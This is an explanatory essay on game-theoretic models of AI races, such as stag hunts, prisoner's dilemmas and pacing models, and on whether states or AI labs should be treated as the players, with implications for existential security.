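# States or AI labs as the players in models of AI races, and what the choice means for existential security

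## What a race model is, and what existential security means

An AI race is a competition to be the first to build artificial intelligence powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most or all of the cognitive work people do, or superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every domain. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The obvious players are states (usually the United States and China) and AI labs (the organisations, mostly companies, that train the most capable models).

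The choice of players matters because people draw advice from these models about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That advice might be for governments, such as a treaty between Washington and Beijing, or for companies, such as a joint slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic. If a model has the wrong players, the advice drawn from it can be addressed to parties who are unable to follow it, even if the mathematics is sound.

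### Building or pausing

Suppose two parties each choose whether to build a superintelligence or to pause. The parties are the players, building and pausing are their actions, and each player receives a payoff, which is a number for how good the outcome is by that player's own preferences. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If only one builds, it loses control of the superintelligence with probability p. This outcome is called doom, and both players get −D. Otherwise the builder gets W and the player that paused gets −L. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI matters, because the first superintelligence either prevents all later ones or ruins everybody.

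With W and L set at 1 and D at 9, so that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the payoffs to one player look like this:

| What happens | Payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I build, the other pauses | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| I pause, the other builds | −(1 − p)L − pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

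At a 5% chance of doom, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Building yields 0.50 instead of 0 against a rival that pauses, and −0.45 instead of −1.40 against a rival that builds. So both build, though both would have preferred a mutual pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual building is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992) stress in *Rethinking Allison's Models* that equilibria can be only loosely related to what anyone wants, since rational players in a prisoner's dilemma played once reach an outcome that each ranks third out of four.

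At 20%, building against a rival that pauses yields −1.00 and pausing yields 0, so pausing becomes the best reply to a pause. Building is still the best reply to building. Mutual pausing and mutual building are therefore both equilibria, and both players prefer mutual pausing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if confident that the other will too.

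Against a rival that builds, building beats pausing by (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive unless doom is certain. The type of game therefore depends on the best reply to a rival that pauses. Building alone beats a mutual pause when (1 − p)W > pD, or equivalently when p < W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, 1% if it is 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal.

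L does not appear in the formula, so however bad losing the race would be, it cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the 20% column, pausing is the better bet once a player thinks the other is at least 44% likely to pause. That threshold rises with L, so a pause between parties that fear each other needs much better verification than a pause between parties that do not, even though the game is a stag hunt in both cases.

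Relaxing some of the assumptions changes the model only a little. If losing is less bad than winning is good, both players prefer racing to a mutual pause when p is very low, so neither would agree to pause. If the slower party's AI could also cause a catastrophe, a high enough p can make pausing the best reply to either choice, which removes the problem of assurance. Neither change moves the threshold, which compares building alone with nobody building.

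The same algebra applies whether the players are the United States and China or Anthropic and OpenAI, but the inputs depend on the player. W and D are values held by a particular player, and p is in practice that player's estimate. A chief executive who expects an aligned superintelligence to cure ageing might put W close to D and need a p of nearly 50% before finding a pause attractive. A head of government worried mainly about the next decade might not consider ageing at all. Two analysts can therefore agree on the formula but disagree about which game is under way because they have different players in mind.

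### Racing to the Precipice

Most formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Everyone in its model races, and each player chooses how much safety to give up for speed, rather than whether to build or pause.

The players are n "teams". Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, e, is how bad a team thinks it is for a rival to win. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at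 e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and would then carry an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with μ, as skill comes to matter more than cutting corners, and once μ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety.

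Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases, one where each team knows its own capability and one where all capabilities are public. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

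Lower enmity reduces risk wherever the model has any, and extra teams generally raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Weak teams are then the ones that cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. The authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a narrow lead takes very little care.

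These results come from a one-shot game in which all sides have identical attitudes, and the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size. The paper calls the players "teams" and leaves open whether a team is a country, a company or a laboratory inside either. It recommends reducing enmity by building trust "between nations and groups", sharing technology and merging projects.

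Some later modellers replaced the teams with states, as in a model from the research organisation RAND, and others with profit-seeking firms. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) kept the mathematics almost intact but made the players firms. This let them study a remedy that suits firms, in which every competitor pledges part of any enormous future profits to good causes. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing, and so works like a cut in enmity. The remedy may not carry over to states, because it is hard to see two rival governments pledging a share of military advantage in the same way.

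### What it takes to be a player

A party can be a player in such a game if it meets three conditions. It needs preferences of its own, so that the payoffs belong to it and not to someone behind it. It needs a real choice between at least two actions. And it needs command over the people who carry out that choice, because otherwise it could announce a pause but not make one happen. A party that carries out someone else's choice is an instrument, and a modeller can leave it out. Labs are instruments if a government decides how fast they go. If the labs decide and the government only funds, protects or praises them, the government is part of the players' environment, however powerful it may be in other respects.

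Modellers who make states the players nearly always assume that each state is a unitary actor, a group that behaves as if it had one set of preferences and full control of its parts. The political scientist Graham Allison made the classic attack on this assumption in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968). He examined the confrontation of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba after discovering Soviet nuclear missiles there. Analysts had explained each side's actions as the reasonable choices of a single strategist. Allison compared them to people who watch chess moves on a screen and infer that one player is moving the pieces. The same moves might come from a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by routine, or from several people with different aims who bargain over every turn.

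Allison's examples touch all three conditions. On preferences, the US Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first defence budget because its share of the total had fallen, even though it received about 4% more money. A government made up of such bodies has no single ranking of outcomes to put in a payoff table. On choice, the Russian tsar in 1914 could order only full mobilisation or none, since his army had no routine for a partial one. On command, after a warning of war in November 1941, General MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers in the Philippines moved to a safer airfield, but the order had not been carried out when the Japanese attacked. In Allison's summary, leaders "can substantially disturb, but not substantially control, the behavior of large organizations".

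Allison's argument also applies to labs, so it is not a reason to prefer them. He took much of the organisational part from Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March, and Cyert and March studied how business firms behave. A lab also has factions, routines and a chief executive who may promise more than the organisation delivers. Its smaller size probably makes it more reasonable to treat a lab as a unitary actor, but doing so is still an assumption.

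Bendor and Hammond defend the simplification, at least for some purposes. Scholars treat a nation as one actor to save their effort for the relations between nations, where game theory has most to offer. Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison attacked a weak version of the single-actor model. It left out uncertainty, costs and benefits spread over time, and the other side's countermoves, so its failure to explain the crisis is little evidence of what a better version could do. They also point out that a model that splits a government into many actors must specify whether those actors share the same goals, because officials who agree on the aim but struggle to coordinate require a very different model from officials with conflicting aims.

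Both sides have a point, and whether a model of an AI race should represent what happens inside each rival depends on what the model is for. It may not need to if the question is why two rivals distrust each other. It does need to if the question is whether a pause would hold, because if labs can evade a pause their government signs, pausing was never an action available to that government.

### Whose survival

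Race models end when someone wins or everyone loses, but existential security concerns the long term. The philosopher Toby Ord defined it in *The Precipice* (2020) as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", and the most important part is that it stays low. *What is existential security*, an online commentary that quotes Ord at length, reproduces the arithmetic. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it could expect to last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The commentary adds, as Ord does not, that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year, over a trillion years, comes to about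 1% in total.

Ord separates preserving humanity's potential, which means getting through the immediate dangers, from protecting it, which means building safeguards that last. Race models are mostly about preserving it. Suppose two players reach the good equilibrium of the stag hunt, where both pause, and the pause then has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. It would have a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. Such a pause might be a good way to give safety researchers more time, but it would not be existential security. Winning the race would not be existential security either if the winner only partly controlled its system.

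"Existential security" has a second sense in international relations, introduced by Nathan Sears. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, used the term for a framework that centres security policy on the survival of humankind. He argued that a national security frame, which aims to protect a state, is badly suited to dangers that threaten everyone and could make those dangers worse. The two senses are broadly compatible, since Ord describes the condition to be reached and Sears specifies whose survival policy should aim to protect. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, has since applied Sears's framework to nuclear weapons.

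In his dissertation, Sears went on to ask why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. The dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Sears found that efforts fail when the great powers fear each other more than they fear the common danger. Three conditions decide which fear prevails, and one of them is the power and interests of domestic groups that try to persuade the state. An AI lab could well be one of those groups, so labs could have a role in the theory even though its main actors are great powers.

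Arguments about AI and security often shift between the survival of a country and the survival of humanity. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, counts seven uses of the word "existential" in the essay. Three refer to an "existential race" with China, and only one refers unambiguously to a danger that AI poses to humanity. Word counts are weak evidence of what someone believes, and the reply grants that Aschenbrenner probably thinks an American lead would protect the whole world. He may be right, but that claim needs its own argument, which is easy to skip when the same word describes both dangers.

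Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that whoever claims to protect humanity also gets to define it, so a dominant set of interests could end up "posing as humanity". They have states and a global security elite in mind, but the same suspicion applies to a lab that says it must win the race for everyone's sake.

In the game of building and pausing, D is the loss from doom for everyone, and L is the loss from defeat by a rival. Calling both defeat and extinction "existential" sets L equal to D, which in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues means setting enmity at 1. With a 20% chance of doom and D at 9, raising L from 1 to 9 leaves the game a stag hunt, but a player now has to be 80% sure that its rival will pause, rather than 44%, before it will pause too. Some states may have good reason to rate defeat that badly, and a lab facing bankruptcy might feel much the same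 about its own end, but neither is a reason to count a player's loss as humanity's.

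## The case for treating states as the players

The argument for treating states as the players starts from the power governments have over AI labs. A lab trains its models in some country, under laws the legislature can change, using chips whose export governments can restrict. A government can forbid a training run, seize the computers or take over the company, and no company has such powers over a government. If the two disagree and the government cares enough, the government gets its way, so on this view a lab's wishes matter only as long as its government doesn't intervene.

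Governments often leave labs alone, but a defender of the view can reply that a government that could stop a training run and doesn't has chosen to accept the pace its labs set. The view also concerns the end of the race more than its present state, since most of the existential risk probably lies near the end. A government may take little interest in a chatbot, but it is unlikely to ignore a system that its generals expect to decide the next war. If it takes charge before such a system exists, it will be the player when the choice matters most, even if labs set the pace today. The argument is weaker when a government does not know what a lab has built, because it has then not chosen to allow it and could take charge too late.

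States can also take actions that labs cannot, such as ratifying a treaty, opening military sites to inspectors or banning chip exports. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), notes that successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to shape who gets advanced technology, and that China and the European Union have launched similar initiatives.

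Finally, states have preferences that a modeller can write down. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states are rational and put survival first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models a moratorium on superintelligence between two states, adds prosperity and international position to survival as aims. A state's aims can change when its government does, but few governments have been indifferent to whether a rival could overpower their country.

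### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues give the position a simple mathematical form. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace, which puts less effort into limiting risk. They choose once, at the same time and with the same information. AGI is certain to arrive, and exactly one country develops it. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
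- B is the payoff to the other country, which still gains something from using the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first against a rival that accelerates. It lies between 0 and ½. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

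The payoffs to one country are below, with illustrative values of 10 for A, 2 for B and ¼ for x.

| What happens | Payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I accelerate, the other does not | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| Neither accelerates | (A + B)/2 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | (A + B)/2 − c | 5 | 3 |
| The other accelerates, I do not | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the rival stays at baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x, and coming first instead of second is worth A − B. The expected gain is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. Now suppose the rival accelerates. Accelerating in reply raises the chance of coming first from x to ½, so the gain is the same, but there is no further price, because both countries bear c already. Accelerating is thus always the best reply to acceleration, and the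 type of game depends on one inequality:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the inequality holds, accelerating is also the best reply to restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and the game is a coordination game in which both countries prefer mutual restraint. In the example the left side is 2, so the inequality holds in one column of the table and fails in the other.

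The inequality is fairly easy to reverse. If cutting corners adds little speed, so that x is 0.45 instead of 0.25, the left side drops from 2 to 0.4, and even the smaller value of c produces a coordination game. The value of c depends on both the probability and the size of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 on the same scale, ten times the value of winning, c exceeds 2 once acceleration raises the probability of catastrophe by more than two percentage points.

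In the RAND model, the harm of losing to a rival affects the type of game, because nobody can pause and a country that shows restraint alongside its rival still has an even chance of coming second. It had no such effect in the game of building and pausing, where two players who both paused were safe from defeat. The worse second place looks, the more tempting acceleration becomes, so diplomacy could also help by making second place look less bad. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If the United States succeeded, its rivals would place a higher value on coming second (B) and have less reason to accelerate.

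### Rounds before AGI arrives

Countries revise their plans as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI either arrives, which ends the game with the payoffs above, or fails to arrive, in which case both countries collect an interim return from the AI they have so far. Write r for the chance that a round passes without AGI, C for each country's interim return when both show restraint, and F for the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries fix their pace for good, mutual restraint is stable when

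((1 − r)/r) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The left side is the temptation from the one-shot game, which weighs less the further off AGI is. The right side is how much more a country earns in the meantime from restraint than from accelerating. This difference may well be negative, since a country that accelerates alone could have better products to sell. In that case, restraint is harder to sustain the further off AGI is, because the interim returns count for more.

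Restraint becomes easier if countries can respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose both stay at baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for ever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Take the prisoner's dilemma in the table, where c is 1, and let the interim return per round be 1 for each country under mutual restraint, 1.5 for a lone accelerator and 0.5 for each when both accelerate. If each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, continued restraint is worth 15 and accelerating first is worth 10.6. The two are equal at 50%, and below that accelerating first is better. With these numbers, the threat of retaliation can restrain two rivals who think AGI is some way off, but the threat weakens as AGI gets closer. Each country must also be able to notice when the other accelerates, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification so much.

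The interim returns fit poorly in a model whose players are countries, because much of that money comes from selling AI products and goes to companies first. A lab that accelerates early collects a large part of the 1.5, while the whole country bears the losses from the years of mutual acceleration that follow. The government would have to supply the patience that sustains the agreement, while the lab would have most of the incentive to break it.

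In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. He also makes the United States and China the players, but the equilibrium of his one-shot game is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring both countries the most growth. He then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. In both papers, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible, but repetition can help or hurt depending on what the players can do to each other between rounds. Sabotage is mostly a state's weapon, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the threat of it.

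### "Countries guide these choices"

Abraham and colleagues describe their model as "mathematically neutral". It is neutral on the size of the risk, since a reader can put in any value of c, but it assumes that states make the decisions. They set aside the tactics of firms and assume that "countries guide these choices", with governments setting priorities and companies following them. They know how much this leaves out, since their report opens with technology companies racing to build AGI, gives Sergey Brin's call for 60-hour weeks at Google as a sign of the pressure, and lists private firms among the actors that future models should include. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) likewise counts two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

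Treating states as the players does little harm when labs and their government want the same thing. If the US government wants to accelerate and American labs were going to accelerate anyway, the outcome is the same whether or not anybody gave an order. The assumption is also reasonable when explaining why two governments fear each other, since the inner workings of each country matter less there.

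Treating states as the players is harder to justify when someone uses the model to argue that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would slow the race. A government can probably speed its labs up with money, electricity and lighter rules. To slow them down, it has to restrain companies that want to go faster and know when they have disobeyed. Abraham and colleagues assume that it can do both, because they treat the baseline pace as an action that each government can simply choose.

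The model shows what happens if this is wrong. In a coordination game, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will show restraint exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. When c is 3, that threshold is two thirds. Suppose Chinese leaders are certain that an American president intends to keep a promise of restraint, but think there is a 40% chance that American labs will accelerate regardless. They then put the chance of American restraint at 60%, which is below the threshold, so China does better to accelerate. The agreement fails even though both governments wanted it and each believed the other was sincere.

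Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own model. They treat nations as rational actors, but note that many people inside each nation are playing games of their own. Their example is the American governing party, which has to think about the next presidential election and may favour short-term decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. Even if every lab obeys its government, then, treating the state as a single actor is a problem, because the government may not pursue the payoffs in the table.

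### How the Cold War made states the default

Modellers of AI races took the idea of states as players from earlier work on arms races, along with the games themselves. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Over the following decades, Thomas Schelling, Glenn Snyder, Robert Jervis and others used games of this kind to explain how countries get stuck in arms races that none of them wants. In Jervis's version, the security dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too, especially when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

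States were the natural players for this work because no authority stood above them to enforce a bargain, and nuclear arsenals belonged to governments. Researchers have since borrowed directly from this work. Patell and Guest, for example, adapt signalling games that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1997.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends this tradition to races for dangerous new technologies. It adapts the model of Armstrong and colleagues by making the players two states and adding luck, so that the better performer is likely but not certain to win. A race is more decisive the more a small lead raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little extra speed is worth more. Armstrong and colleagues had found that rivals take the greatest risks when they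 can see each other's capabilities, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only in highly decisive races. In other races, openness is safer than secrecy, because rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete less.

Their historical cases show how much a race can depend on what rivals believe. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 also spurred the United States to race, but it did so by openly showing that the two countries were close. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear weapons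 in secret and set off no race with its rivals.

The paper also describes how the atomic bomb project changed. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans and British were confident that a bomb was feasible. Spending then rose, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, had cost 0.4% of GDP.

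These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, and the missile race was partly a contest to build more missiles rather than to invent them. They are also a limited guide to AI because governments ran every one of these programmes, so there was no separate question of whether the people building the weapon would stop if their government did.

In a later essay on AI, published in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. If he is right, a nuclear power that comes second in the race is still safe from invasion. A − B is then smaller than many advocates of racing suppose, and the race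 is more likely to be a coordination game. In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so an unfounded fear of being disarmed can do as much damage as a well-founded one. Both points apply to states in particular, since labs have no nuclear deterrent.

### Governments built the bomb, but companies build AI

Comparisons with nuclear weapons are now common in American debate about AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, reports that a congressional commission on China called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes the commission's proposal as a centralised effort in which the state would lead and coordinate private companies' work. The commission's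 call for the state to lead is some evidence that it was not leading at the time.

That is the main objection to the analogy, and to treating states as the players, which often comes with it. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) observes that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector, unlike in the 1940s. Gibbons notes that only the president can order an American nuclear launch, whereas the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release a model that could eventually help others to harm millions of people. A commentary in the South China Morning Post concedes that private contractors such as DuPont and Chrysler worked on the bomb, but argues that Washington has since gone from a "sovereign owner" to a "mere tenant".

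Patell and Guest, whose paper concentrates on the US government, offer three replies. First, the government can buy what it needs from companies that remain independent, just as it buys many of its weapons from defence contractors. The Pentagon has already made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, the government and the labs may become more closely entwined. Third, adversaries may believe that they are already entwined, whether or not it is true. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power.

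The argument from perception is the best of these, though it covers only some questions. If Beijing sees American labs as arms of the American state, it will respond to their progress as it would to a government programme, and a model with two states may predict its fears quite well. But its belief gives Washington no control over the labs. Closer ties are only a forecast, and if they develop, they will support using states as the players in a later stage of the race.

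Government purchases are weaker evidence that states control AI labs. Abraham and colleagues cite a projection of $200 billion a year in private AI investment, about a thousand times the ceiling on one of those Pentagon awards. A missile contractor has few other customers, so its work usually stops when the government cancels an order, but a lab that lost its Pentagon contract could keep training models for its other customers. The government would have to use the law or force to stop it, so the case for treating states as the players depends on whether a government would use those powers against its own leading companies in time.

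## The case for treating labs as the players

Until a government uses its powers over AI labs, the labs set the pace. Their managers decide which AI model to train next, how much computing power to use, how long to test the model and when to release it, and these are the decisions that race models are about. A defender of treating labs as the players can accept that a government could overrule any of these decisions. That possibility is then part of the labs' environment, and it changes what a lab expects to gain from racing while leaving the choice to the lab's managers.

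Labs also meet the conditions for being a player fairly well. A chief executive can stop a training run by instructing the company's own staff. Labs have preferences of their own, too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. Both men described the preferences of a player in a stag hunt, and neither was reporting a government's view.

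A lab's closest rivals are often in the same country. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as examples of companies in fierce competition, and all seven are American. A model that treats the United States as a single player cannot represent a race among them. Suppose Chinese companies stopped developing AI tomorrow. American labs would slow down if the race were between states, but they would continue at nearly the same speed if it were between labs, because Anthropic, for example, would still be competing with OpenAI. The second outcome seems more likely, at least while the labs are competing for the same customers.

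Governments also tend to learn of advances late. A lab can use a model internally before releasing it, and unless it tells officials, they may find out no sooner than the public does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei portrays political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. He writes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. As the head of a lab, he has an interest in describing governments as slow, but the case for treating states as the players depends on governments acting quickly enough to take charge in time.

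### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. At any time, each firm can set its speed of development anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a disaster hazard, a chance per unit of time that all their profits end for good. The hazard can grow as AI gets further ahead of safety. The firms can avoid it by "pacing", a term from a 2026 campaign by lab leaders and employees, which here means advancing along the threshold at speed g.

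A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Suppose they start level with each other and with the threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. With a discount rate of r, the whole stream of profits is worth this multiple of current yearly profit:

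1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster could end them at any time. The stream is then worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year under racing and 5% under pacing, so pacing is at least as good once the hazard reaches 0.05, roughly a 5% chance of disaster per year. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount as it is under the rising hazard.

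This condition tells the firms which joint outcome is better, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when pacing is better. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival does not slow down in return. It gains from slowing alone only if the hazard is higher than that. A firm that is behind cannot reduce the danger at all, because the leader's AI determines the hazard. With α at 0.3, β at 0.2 and r at 0.15, the two cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15:

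| Yearly hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

The middle region resembles the stag hunt, so two firms can be stuck racing even at a hazard of 0.10, or a 63% chance of disaster within ten years. The width of this region is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm each firm's progress does to the other. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and pacing becomes the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10.

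Whether the firms race also depends on how far above the threshold they start. If both are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up and then pace. If they are far above it, a pause would mean years of lost growth while their existing AI remained dangerous, so they race. At a hazard of 0.10 in the example, they race once they are more than 1.6 years of full-speed work beyond the threshold, a gap that would take a pause of about 3.2 years to close. Labs that wait too long to cooperate may therefore no longer want to.

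Permanent pacing would be existential security in Ord's sense, because the hazard is zero on the threshold and remains zero. But pacing is made much easier by the model's assumptions that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and that it keeps rising at the same speed whatever they do. If a real threshold were uncertain, two firms could pass it while believing they were still pacing.

### Hidden models and slow detection

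The results above require each firm to see how capable the other's AI is. To represent labs that keep new models private, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of length L between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for L years before its rival notices, and by then it has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can respond by racing, but it never closes the gap because both firms have the same top speed.

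In the example, pacing at a hazard of 0.06 survives a lag of at most one year. At 0.10 it survives a lag of up to 5.8 years, and at 0.15 or above it survives a lag of any length. Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because a small gain from cheating is then enough to break the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) track it. A hidden model may not be harmless before its release, however, since a lab could lose control of a system it had only used internally.

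Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, studies firms that can stop racing but cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stand still. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, the firms may also race forever in equilibrium, which makes disaster certain.

Trust matters as well, since a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. In a version where both firms would prefer to stop at the outset if the other did, every equilibrium ends in disaster if suspicion is strong. If suspicion is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Better detection can make the outcome worse before further improvements make it better, because a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for its rival to stop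 first.

### Whether the results fit the United States and China

Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition". The algebra would be the same, but the inputs would probably change, and so would the kind of game.

Firms in a growing market can both profit from progress, so α would naturally be well above β. Governments worried about relative power may mind a rival's advance almost as much as they value their own, which would put β close to α. If β rises from 0.2 to 0.29 in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.005, while the upper cutoff stays at 0.15. At a hazard of 0.02, two such governments would prefer pacing together to racing together, while two firms would prefer racing. Racing would still be an equilibrium for the governments, so they would need a reason to trust each other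 before slowing down, but trust alone would not be enough for the firms. A government that wants AI mainly for economic growth would behave more like a firm.

In a disaster, the firms in the model also lose only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if the players bear any of the wider losses. A government presumably would bear some of them, so on payoffs alone, restraint is more attractive to states than to firms.

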